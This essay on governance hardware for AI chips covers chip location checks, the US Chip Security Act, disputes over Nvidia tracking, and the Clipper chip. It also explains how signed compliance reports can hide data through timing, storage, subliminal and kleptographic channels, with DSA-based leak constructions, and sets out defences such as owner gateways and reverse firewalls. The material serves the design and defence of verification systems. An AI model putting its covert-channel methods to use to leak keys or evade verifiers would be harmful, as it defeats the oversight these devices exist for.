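| The software version, if the reply includes an attestation | The verifier may want proof that genuine firmware produced the signature | Leaving it out, and relying on the key alone |

A signature can also contain hidden data, which the next section covers.

These details reveal more when someone collects them from many chips. If 20,000 chips answer from the same place every day, the verifier can tell roughly how large the cluster is and when part of it goes offline. IAPS lists this as a benefit and suggests that regulators could detect large clusters in a region and roughly estimate the size of the model being trained there. The cluster's owner might well call that surveillance, even though no weights or data leave the chips.

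It also matters who runs the landmark servers. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chipmakers run them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, asks exporters or owners to start the checks. *CSET's Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would keep the data away from a chipmaker with a commercial interest in it, but it would do less to reassure a Chinese or Gulf owner, whose main worry may be the US government.

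Petrie and colleagues describe a way to disclose less by reversing the roles. The governance device sends the challenge to the landmark and times the reply itself. If the device doesn't identify itself, the landmark receives a network address but no indication of which chip sent the challenge. The device then signs only the statement "this device is in an allowable area", so the verifier doesn't learn even its rough position. However, the verifier has to trust the device's clock, because an owner who could slow that clock would make a distant landmark look close.

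### Receiving signals without replying

Dalrymple's flexHEG design does not need a reply, because the device would work out its own location from satellite signals that arrive through a data diode.

A satellite positioning receiver can calculate where it is by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, each of which broadcasts its orbit and the exact time. Europe's Galileo system also signs the data in its broadcasts, so a receiver can reject forged messages. But the signature doesn't prove where the receiver picked up the signal. An owner could receive genuine signals with an antenna in Malaysia and relay them to a chip in China, and the chip would calculate the antenna's position.

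The only trace of this trick is the delay. Relaying a signal over 2,000 kilometres of fibre takes at least 10 milliseconds, which a receiver could detect if it had its own accurate clock. A quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million is wrong by 10 milliseconds in less than three hours. The device would therefore need a far steadier clock, set before the owner received the device.

If the device never sends anything back, the verifier learns nothing about any particular chip, so the check is useful only if it leads to some further step. For example, an inspector could visit and read the result from a display, or the owner could copy a short signed statement from the device, examine it, and pass it on. Both methods reintroduce an outgoing channel, but it is slow and the owner can monitor it.

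Alternatively, the device could refuse to work outside the permitted area. The verifier would then infer that any working chip was inside that area, but couldn't tell whether somebody had defeated the device. Anyone who jammed the satellite signals could also shut down the owner's cluster. This arrangement protects the owner's secrets best but puts availability most at risk. It is also a form of geofencing, which the main US proposal deliberately does not require.

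### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was introduced on 8 May 2025, and the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed on 15 May. The original House text would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required the Secretary of Commerce to study two much more intrusive measures, "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce would then have had to require any measures it found appropriate, while giving priority to confidentiality.

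The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, then offered the act as an addition to the annual defence bill in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. Under this text, Commerce has a year to require some mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern". Four kinds would qualify:

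- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations, here meaning written confirmations by a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that it can account for all the chips
- pings to a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers, and the first two mechanisms don't require the chip to send anything. The text also rules out requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks. That makes compliance cheaper, but any on-chip check would then run in software or firmware, which later updates could extend.

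The June text no longer contains the words "workload verification" or the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. But Commerce must still study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation, and may later require enhanced mechanisms. A future Secretary could probably use this broad wording to bring back workload checks without a new law, although Commerce must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Commerce may also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip.

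By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but wasn't yet law. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the act and two related bills into the defence package, and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Congress expected to release the package within days, and the final wording may differ from the June version.

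### Arguments over the act

Smuggling is the strongest argument for the act. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Inspections alone may not catch the smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial-number stickers. Such replicas would fail a location check that requires the chip to sign a fresh challenge.

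Supporters also say the act poses little threat to owners. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, responds to the charge that the act requires a backdoor, kill switch or spyware by saying that the act explicitly forbids them. That overstates the relevant clause, which says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. The clause doesn't stop a chipmaker from building a kill switch or another law from requiring one.

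Critics have questioned whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in an interview recounted by Newsroom America that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary prototype already exists for the Nvidia H100. A public trial would be better evidence than the association's letter or Foster's recollection. Testers could place chips at undisclosed sites and let a well-funded team try to disguise the chips' locations.

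Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Rehman, by contrast, complains that the bill is too weak. It requires only periodic inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for them, and enhanced mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after it passes.

CSET concludes that location checks would generate useful leads and make smuggling more expensive at a feasible cost, but that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost to the government at about $12 million through 2031, so cost is unlikely to settle the dispute.

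A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, which may matter more to owners who fear surveillance than the other shortcomings do. A Chinese firm can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check. A regulator who wants to stop such rentals needs information about customers or workloads, so even a successful location system could create pressure for more intrusive reporting.

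### Evidence in the H20 case

China summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025, when the original version of the act was before Congress. That version required a study of ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function, so a Chinese buyer had good reason to worry about future American chips. But the bill was not evidence about the H20, which Nvidia was already selling under existing law.

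The regulator also said that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's existing chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a statement quoted by Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. In the quoted text, the regulator names no expert, circuit or firmware version. American researchers had been openly proposing such functions for some time. IAPS, for example, discussed remote lockdown as something regulators might do in future. The regulator may have mistaken a proposal for a description of existing chips, or treated it as one because that was convenient.

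Neither the regulator nor Nvidia, in its denial, supported its position with the kind of test that could have narrowed the disagreement.

The location claim would have been the easier one to test, because an H20 has to send something out to report its location. A laboratory could X-ray the circuit board for a radio, then run the chip on an isolated network that imitates the internet and record everything it sends. China had H20s in its own data centres and could have done this without Nvidia's help. A captured message containing location data would have strongly supported the charge. Finding none would have been weaker evidence against it, because the chip might report its location only under conditions the laboratory didn't reproduce.

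Remote shutdown is much harder to rule out by observation, because the laboratory doesn't know what command to send. Nvidia would have had to let independent experts read the firmware's source code, build it and confirm that the result matched the firmware on the chips. Even that would leave the circuits unexamined. A buyer who urgently needs protection could more simply keep the chips off any network that reaches the outside, which blocks both the location report and a shutdown command sent over the network.

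### Nvidia's own tracking software

Later in 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service for monitoring fleets of its chips and repeated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Customers install a small program, or agent, on their servers that sends readings to a portal run by Nvidia. The company described the agent as open source and said it could read data but not change how a GPU operates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off smuggled chips, but could probably use the data to work out how they got to China.

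*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the previously optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say whether BIS would receive data outside audits. Signed reporting works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older H20.

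Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check needs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, it records software versions, network and disk details, and graphs of utilisation, temperature and power use. It keeps the data for 365 days by default, though the customer can change this. Nvidia's documentation for the agent (2026) also lists clock speeds, memory and error events. These readings overlap heavily with the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. Nvidia could probably tell when a customer was training a model, depending on how often the agent takes readings.

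The location part looks more limited by comparison. Customers can group their machines into "compute zones" by data centre or country, but they assign these labels themselves, so a label doesn't prove where a machine is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system assesses location from server telemetry and communication delays. A delay-based check could assess location without a year of power and utilisation records.

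None of this contradicts Nvidia's denial, since a program that customers knowingly install is not a hidden function. The open-source agent is also better evidence than the denial, because an owner can read the code, build the program from source and inspect the data before it leaves. But the owner can't use the code to check the closed firmware underneath, or verify what Nvidia does with the data after receiving it.

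Some customers seem willing to accept the bargain. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. An owner with military or state secrets may not be as willing.

### How far the Clipper comparison holds

The Clipper chip, which Nvidia cited in its denial, encrypted each call with an 80-bit session key, using a cipher called Skipjack whose design was classified. It also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the session key encrypted with a key unique to that chip, the chip's identification number, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering. Two government agencies each held half of the unique key. Investigators with legal authority could read the identification number, obtain both halves, recover the session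 key and listen to the call. A receiving chip decrypted a call only if the field had a valid checksum.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same scheme and found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so a random field would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. A user could try random fields until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average with the card. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and investigators would recover nothing useful from the field.

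The flaw therefore helped users escape surveillance but didn't let strangers listen in. It is a poor example of a backdoor exposing users to criminals, although the agencies' store of keys would have been an obvious target for thieves. It better illustrates how a review that covers only the main component of a governance device could miss a problem. Outside cryptographers had examined the Skipjack cipher in 1993 and found no weakness, but the fault was in the protocol around it.

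The comparison with Clipper is unfair to location checks in two ways. Clipper let the authorities listen to people's calls, while a bare location check gives them only a chip's identity and its distance from a landmark server. Also, someone who stole Clipper's stored keys could decrypt users' calls, but a landmark server stores only public keys, which are no use to a thief. Even a stolen private key would let someone fake a chip's location but not read its weights.

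The comparison with Clipper is fairer where trust is concerned. In both cases a government presses for a function that the owner can't remove, in a product the owner can't fully inspect, and foreign customers have reason to buy elsewhere. The resemblance is much closer if the device also monitors workloads, because it then reads the owner's data on behalf of an authority. Chip owners are also in a worse political position. Clipper's opponents were largely American companies and citizens, who could put pressure on their own government. The June text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, so the owners who bear the risk of surveillance are mostly abroad.

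## How data can be hidden inside a permitted report

The signed reply in a location check contains a long, random-looking number. A device could be made to send information that nobody agreed to by encoding it in that number or in the timing of the reply. Other governance reports have the same weakness, however short they are.

As an example, suppose that the governance device on each AI chip sends the verifier one report a day with four fields:

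- the chip's identification number
- the date
- a yes or no to the question "Has this chip stayed within its agreed limit?"
- a digital signature over the other three fields

The verifier already knows the chip numbers and the date, so an honest report gives it at most one new bit. A dishonest device could also use the report to send out an encryption key or part of a model.

### The confinement problem

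The general problem predates AI chips. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its supplier. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence for a complaint.

One of Lampson's examples closely resembles a governance report. A program's supplier has to receive a bill each time a customer uses the program, so the program can encode data in the bill. Restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but Lampson thought eliminating it would take much more.

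Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must not remember anything from one use to the next. Otherwise it could collect data and pass it to the supplier the next time the supplier ran the program. A governance device can't follow this rule because it has to keep a running count and a signing key, so it could store a stolen secret for months and release it in a later report. Lampson also required that any untrusted program that a confined program calls be confined too. In a governance device, that would apply to a signing chip or a network card from another supplier.

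To block leaks through the bill, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer decides everything that goes into the bill. Lampson admitted that this sounds absurd, but compared it to a purchase order, where the customer works out the price from published rates and the supplier can refuse the job. For a governance report, the owner's equipment would compute what the report should contain and when it should be sent, and release only a report that matches. The owner can work out the chip number, the date and, with good records, the answer. The signature is difficult because only the device has the key that produces it.

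### Where the daily report has room

A storage channel carries hidden data in something the device writes and the recipient later reads. If the verifier's software accepts the four fields in any order, the device can choose among 24 orders, enough to carry 4.6 bits. Spare bytes, optional error codes and a choice between "yes" and "YES" add capacity. The verifier's software ignores these differences, but an accomplice who sees the same report can read them.

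A timing channel hides data in the moment a report is sent. Suppose the device may report at any time within an hour, and the recipient can read the send time to the nearest millisecond. The device can then choose among 3.6 million moments, which adds about 22 bits of hidden data. Network delays will blur the timing and slow the leak, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get information through a noisy channel however small the signal is, as long as it isn't zero.

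A subliminal channel hides data in the report's signature. It is the hardest of these channels to detect because the report is correct in every field, arrives on time and passes the signature check.

### Simmons and the missile silos

The idea of subliminal channels came from arms control. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

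ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the plan, in which trucks would move 100 missiles between the silos, often carrying dummy loads to confuse observers. A sealed unit at each silo would detect whether a missile was there, and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets would authenticate the answer. The Soviets could count the answers, but only the Americans would know which serial number belonged to which silo. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, realised that the module could hide extra information in its authenticated answers, and that ten bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

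Some of the history is uncertain. One ScienceBlogs reader doubted that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles, and the author suggests that Simmons may have confused them with another type. The US National Security Agency reportedly accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. By Simmons's account, the Americans dropped the plan because of its cost. The arrangement was still very similar to governance hardware. In both, a device that one side trusts sits next to the other side's secrets and sends out a yes or no.

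In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons explains the principle with a one-bit example. The host, who corresponds to the chip owner, decrypts every outgoing message with a public key and checks that it contains only the agreed words. But the device secretly has two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same words. The device uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host finds nothing hidden in the decrypted message, because the hidden bit is conveyed by which of the two valid encrypted versions the device sends.

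Common signature schemes allow far more than two versions. The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government standard from the 1990s, uses three public numbers p, q and g, and a private key x. To sign a message m, the device first computes its hash, H(m). It then does the following:

1. It picks a new random number k, smaller than q.
2. It computes r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q.
3. It computes s = k⁻¹(H(m) + xr) mod q. The signature is the pair (r, s).

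Different values of k give different valid signatures. A dishonest device can therefore encrypt a secret so that it looks random and use the result as k. An accomplice who knows x can rearrange step 3 to get k = s⁻¹(H(m) + xr) mod q, then decrypt k to recover the secret. In elliptic-curve versions of DSA, k is often 256 bits long, so each signature can carry up to 256 hidden bits.

The owner can't prevent this by asking to see k. Anyone who knows k for a single signature can use the same equation to calculate x, and an owner with x could forge reports.

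### Devices that leak keys to their maker

Simmons's high-capacity channel works only if the accomplice already has the signing key. A chipmaker might, if it generated the keys at the factory and kept copies. Young and Yung, in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed that a maker without a copy could have the device leak the key to it. In simplified form, the attack works like this:

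1. The maker picks a secret number X, computes the public key Y = gˣ mod p with X as the exponent, and builds only Y into the device.
2. The device signs its first report with an honestly random number, k₁, and remembers it.
3. For the second report, the device raises Y to the power k₁, hashes the result, and uses the hash as k₂.
4. The maker intercepts both reports. Checking the first signature reveals g to the power k₁, though not k₁ itself. The maker raises this to the power X, which gives the same number that the device hashed in step 3.
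5. The maker now knows k₂ and can calculate the signing key from the second signature.

With one report a day, the maker would have the signing key after two days. Young and Yung also showed how the same two signatures could carry another 160 bits of arbitrary data. They compare this with about 14 bits per signature for an earlier channel that Simmons found in DSA.

Without the maker's secret, nobody can feasibly distinguish these reports from ones that contain no hidden data, so a month of clean traffic records is almost worthless as evidence against this kind of leak. An engineer who took the device apart could find Y and the altered code, but still could not read what other devices had leaked.

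Dual EC, a random-number generator that the US standards agency approved and later withdrew, may have been a real case. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give it as an example in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*. Whoever chose its built-in constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. Buyers could not tell from the full specification whether anyone had such a secret.

### How much a report can leak

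The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, using the best possible coding. For governance reports, a simple upper bound is

capacity ≤ R × log₂ N bits per second,

where R is the number of messages per second and N is the number of versions of each message that the recipient can tell apart. Noise lowers the true figure. If the recipient misreads one bit in ten at random, for example, the best code delivers about 0.53 bits for each bit sent.

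With 256 free bits in each signature, N is 2²⁵⁶ and log₂ N is 256. If 100,000 chips each send one report a day, their reports can carry a total of 25.6 million hidden bits, or 3.2 megabytes, per day. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model would take 312,500 days. The table shows how this changes if the chips report more often.

| Reports from each chip | Hidden data from 100,000 chips | Time to leak a 1 TB model |
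|---|---|---|
| One a day | 3.2 MB a day | 856 years |
| One an hour | 77 MB a day | 36 years |
| One a minute | 4.6 GB a day | 217 days |
| One a second | 276 GB a day | 3.6 days |

With daily reports, the weights would be safe for practical purposes, while reports every second could leak the whole model in less than a working week. But in every row of the table, a single report can hold a 256-bit encryption key.

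Secrets of intermediate size, such as a laboratory's training code and its notes on what worked, are also at risk. The devices could send 3.2 megabytes a day, or roughly half a million words of plain text, which is probably more than enough for both.

Frequent signing used to be too slow for most devices, which helps explain why few people worried about these channels. Hartl, Annessi and Zseby (2017), in *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA*, argue that faster signature schemes have changed this, because a device can now sign every packet or sensor reading. This concern applies to proposals for continuous chip telemetry. If a device signs a power reading every second, the signatures can leak data at the rate in the bottom row, even if the readings are harmless.

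The simplest way to reduce the total amount of hidden data is to send fewer signatures. If the 100,000 devices reported to one device inside the building, which then signed a single daily statement for the whole cluster, the signature could carry 32 bytes of hidden data a day instead of 3.2 megabytes, though that is still enough to leak a cryptographic key.

### Letting the owner read the report first

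An owner can check a report properly only if they can read it. Well-encrypted text looks random, so an owner without the decryption key can't distinguish an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted secret. A report with 1,000 bytes of encrypted text has room for 31 keys of 256 bits each. Inspection would reveal only the message's length and when it was sent.

The verifier rarely needs this kind of secrecy. It needs to know that the owner didn't write or alter the report, and a signature on readable text shows that. If the parties want to keep outsiders from reading the report in transit, the owner can check it and then encrypt it with software the owner chose.

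Simmons's analysis of treaty monitoring shows that the type of cryptography determines when the host can check messages. With a pair of keys, the host can hold the checking key in advance and read each message before forwarding it, but can't forge one. With a single shared key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, so the host receives the key only after the exchange. Checking afterwards might be enough to stop a leak of model weights, since the owner would notice long before a terabyte had left, but it would be too late to stop a leak of an encryption key.

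In practice, the device would pass its report to a small gateway computer that the owner built, and would have no other connection to the outside. The gateway would do four things:

1. Compare the chip number, date and answer with the owner's records.
2. Check that every byte matches the one permitted format.
3. Check the signature against the device's public key.
4. Hold the report until the scheduled time, then send it.

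An owner could also use the gateway to block an accurate report of a violation. The verifier would therefore treat a missing report as a warning and perhaps send an inspector.

### Removing the device's choices

A fixed format closes the storage channels in the ordinary fields. If the fields have a set order, each value can be written in only one way, and there is no spare space, the gateway can reject any report that breaks the format. The device could still send a false answer, but the owner's records would show the discrepancy. The device could also still hide data in the report's timing or signature.

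The gateway can close most of the timing channel by releasing every report at a fixed moment. It should also send the reports in a fixed order, such as by chip number. Cankaya and colleagues warn that the order in which messages from many sources leave a building can carry a great deal of data. For 100,000 reports, the order alone could carry about 1.5 million bits (190 kilobytes) if somebody could coordinate the devices.

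Location checks can't delay replies for long, because the delay enlarges the circle of possible locations. The parties would have to accept either a less precise location or some leakage through the timing of replies.

Missing reports can also carry information. Suppose ordinary faults stop 100 of the 100,000 chips from reporting each day. Dishonest devices that shared a secret could fake these faults and choose which 100 chips failed. That choice would carry about 1,136 bits, enough for four encryption keys. The owner could withhold some reports at random to scramble the pattern, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for other kinds of failure, or remove any device after its first unexplained fault. With either option, the verifier would lose some of its information.

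#### Deterministic and unique signatures

Removing the randomness from k does not by itself stop a device from hiding data there. In deterministic signature schemes such as EdDSA, the device calculates k from the message and a secret, so an honest device always signs the same report in the same way. However, the owner can't confirm that the device followed this procedure without knowing its secret. *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* (Hartl, 2018) points out that a channel can exist wherever a message has more than one valid signature, even if the official procedure would produce only one of them. Hartl and colleagues found that this gives EdDSA a high-capacity channel, and concluded that none of the existing countermeasures gave enough protection.

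Ateniese, Magri and Venturi proved in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (2015) that, for many signature schemes, a single random bit per signature is enough for a device to leak its signing key over time without detection. At one hidden bit a day, leaking a 256-bit key would take less than nine months.

A scheme with unique signatures prevents data from being hidden in the choice of signature, because each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. BLS, which is popular with blockchain developers, is one such scheme. The owner needs only the public key to check that a signature is the valid one.

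The proof assumes that the device always produces valid signatures. A malicious device might behave correctly until it receives a particular trigger, then output its secret key in place of a signature. This is a realistic concern for location checks, where the verifier could send the trigger in place of a random challenge. The gateway would have to block the invalid signature. A device that generates its own keys could also hide data in a new public key, so it should generate its keys before it can access any of the owner's secrets.

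Deterministic signing has a drawback for the verifier too. Preuß Mattsson (2024), in *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures*, notes that deterministic elliptic-curve signatures may be vulnerable to an attacker who measures the device or disturbs it while it signs, and recommends adding fresh randomness. The owner of an AI chip has the physical access needed for such an attack and might use it to steal the signing key and forge reports. The verifier therefore has a security reason to want randomness in these signatures that is as good as the owner's reason for not wanting it.

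#### Randomness from both sides

The two sides can resolve this by generating the randomness together. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposes signatures that provably contain no subliminal channel, with treaty verification as one application. Cankaya and colleagues use a simpler method for network traffic. Each party commits to a random number, both then reveal their numbers, and a device combines them, so neither party can control the result.

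A signature needs a variation on this, because the owner mustn't learn k. With DSA, it could work as follows:

1. The device picks k₁ and sends the owner A, which is g to the power k₁, mod p.
2. The owner replies with a random number, k₂.
3. The device signs using k = k₁ + k₂.
4. The owner multiplies A by g to the power k₂ and checks that the result, mod p and then mod q, equals the r in the signature.

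The device commits to k₁ before it sees k₂, so it can't choose k to encode a hidden message. The owner never sees k₁, so they can't calculate the signing key. In the elliptic-curve version, s and −s are both valid, so the device can still hide one bit in its choice between them unless the parties agree always to use the smaller.

This requires a live exchange for every signature, and a dishonest device could still hide data by faking failures. Once it receives k₂, it can work out the resulting signature and claim a failure to get another attempt, which lets it choose among several signatures. A limit of 16 attempts would let it hide up to four bits per signature. The safest limit is one attempt, with the owner treating the device as faulty if that attempt fails.

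#### Cryptographic reverse firewalls

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz define a cryptographic reverse firewall as a machine that protects its user from the user's own computer by modifying the messages the computer sends and receives. The firewall must not break the protocol when the computer runs it correctly, must preserve the protocol's security when the computer doesn't, and must stop the computer from leaking information through the messages.

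The firewall works only with public information and holds none of the device's secrets. In governance hardware, this means the owner can build the firewall without being able to forge reports, so the verifier doesn't need to trust it. An owner who doubts one supplier can also put several firewalls in a row, since one good firewall is enough. Active wardens apply a similar idea to all of a facility's network traffic.

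Ateniese and colleagues use signature schemes in which anyone can turn one valid signature into another, chosen at random from all valid signatures for the same message. The firewall checks the device's signature and replaces it with a random one, which destroys any data hidden in the device's choice of signature. Ordinary DSA signatures don't allow this, so designers would have to choose a suitable scheme before building the hardware.

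Ateniese and colleagues also proved that such a firewall must shut down permanently when it receives an invalid signature. Otherwise the device could send data as a pattern of valid and invalid signatures, and an outsider could read it by seeing which reports arrived. Shutting down limits this leak but doesn't remove it, because a device that can choose which day of the year to fail can still send about 8.5 bits.

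For a short daily report, a unique signature and an owner's gateway are probably the simplest combination, because the firewall then has nothing to randomise. This may change, because BLS depends on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, and the main post-quantum signature standards allow many valid signatures for each message. More complicated exchanges are harder to protect. *Subversion-resilient key-exchange in the post-quantum world* (Niot, 2025) extends reverse firewalls to post-quantum key exchange, but describes continuing difficulties in designing them for practical secure connections.

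### Why slow leaks are hard to tolerate

Lampson suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might cap a channel's capacity, since this would be cheaper than closing it. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in a 1975 paper. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the paper concluded that systems could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the subtler channels would slow them unreasonably. Blocking timing channels completely would require giving each program a clock that depended only on its own activity, and people outside the system could still time programs with real clocks.

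In 1985, the US Department of Defense turned this compromise into guidance in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. The Orange Book treated covert channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings and those above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth. It also recommended that systems be able to audit channels faster than one bit every ten seconds. These limits made some sense when the main worry was the theft of large documents from a shared computer.

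Bandwidth limits give very little protection to an encryption key. Even at one bit every ten seconds, a 256-bit key takes only 43 minutes to leak. The daily governance report can leak only about 0.003 bits per second from each chip, but that is still enough to deliver a complete key every day. The result also depends on whether an assessor counts chips individually or together. A single chip would pass easily, but 100,000 chips together could leak about 296 bits per second, nearly three times the Orange Book's figure for a high-bandwidth channel.

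A more useful limit would apply to the total number of bits that all the devices together could leak while a secret was still valuable. For an encryption key, that total has to be well below the key's length. If a device leaks 200 bits of a 256-bit key, the attacker has only 2⁵⁶ possibilities left to try, and a purpose-built machine could already search that many in a few days in 1998.

Owners can limit the damage from leaked keys by changing them often. If the countermeasures reduce the leak to one bit a day and the owner changes keys every month, an attacker learns at most 31 bits of each 256-bit key, and the other 225 are far too many to guess. This works only if the new key doesn't depend on the old one, and it doesn't protect model weights or a training method, because the owner can't replace those as they can a key.

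Some secrets are too small for any cap to protect. Deliberately omitting one report could reveal whether a military is using a particular cluster this week. Cankaya and colleagues consider it "likely futile" to try to rule out even single-bit leaks. To protect such a fact, the owner would have to keep it from the device, which is difficult because the device is meant to observe what the chip is doing.

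## Information barriers in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because their instruments have to examine a secret closely but report almost nothing about it. Past arms treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, and inspectors could verify those limits by checking missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty on warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, because a state could otherwise hand over dummies and keep its weapons.

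Radiation measurements could settle the question, since all nuclear weapons contain radioactive material. But a good measurement would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium a warhead contains and how it is arranged. Nuclear-armed states keep these facts secret, and passing them to a state without nuclear weapons would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American laboratories have therefore worked since the late 1980s on information barriers, devices that measure secret data and release only an agreed result, usually pass or fail.

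### From the detector to the light

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, was an attempt by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to place plutonium from weapons under international inspection. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the instrument its experts specified, known as the AVNG. An inspection would go roughly like this:

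1. The operator calibrates the instrument, measures the background radiation and checks the neutron counter with a sample of californium. None of this involves secrets.
2. The container goes into a shielded enclosure with two detectors. One records the energies of gamma rays, which differ between isotopes, and the other counts neutrons. They work simultaneously, so that secret data spends less time in memory.
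3. Simple computers work out whether plutonium is present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and the mass. They have no hard drives. The secret data sits in memory that goes blank without power, and the program sits on chips that nobody can rewrite.
4. Another computer compares the results with the agreed limits. The ratio has to be below 0.1 and the mass above a threshold.
5. The answers pass through a circuit that carries signals in only one direction, and a display shows yes or no.

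A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cuts the power and so erases the data if anyone tries to get into the system during a secret measurement. The instrument also has an open mode, in which inspectors can measure unclassified samples and see all the raw data. The watchdog doesn't signal to the measuring equipment which mode is in use. This makes it harder to rig the equipment to work properly in tests but not in real inspections. A rigged program might still infer the mode from the radiation, because the unclassified samples may be quite unlike a weapon component.

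### What each side needs to know

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call it certification when the host (the state that owns the warhead) checks that a device can't reveal secrets, even if it breaks down, and authentication when the inspector checks that the light reflects a genuine measurement.

The two checks conflict. The host wants to build the device and keep it on its own premises, but a host with that much control could build "a machine that always gives you a green light", as Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). An inspector who built the device could just as easily include a hidden transmitter.

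Secrets can also leak by routes other than the display. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) recommends filtering the power supply and suppressing radio emissions. It warns that any control signal crossing the barrier, such as an error message, could carry information in the opposite direction. Even a badge that records radiation dose could defeat the barrier, because an inspector could wear one into the room and leave with the reading.

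The parties also have to decide what counts as a warhead. An attribute test like the AVNG's checks a few agreed properties. It needs no secret reference data, but a host that knows the thresholds also knows which fakes would pass. A template test compares the object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This test is harder to fool and can take minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the recording, which is secret.

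### Three decades of prototypes

American engineers built two prototype attribute systems. They demonstrated the first at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the second, which measured six attributes, the following summer. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, Russian visitors chose a plutonium sample for a repeat measurement and saw the watchdog shut the system down.

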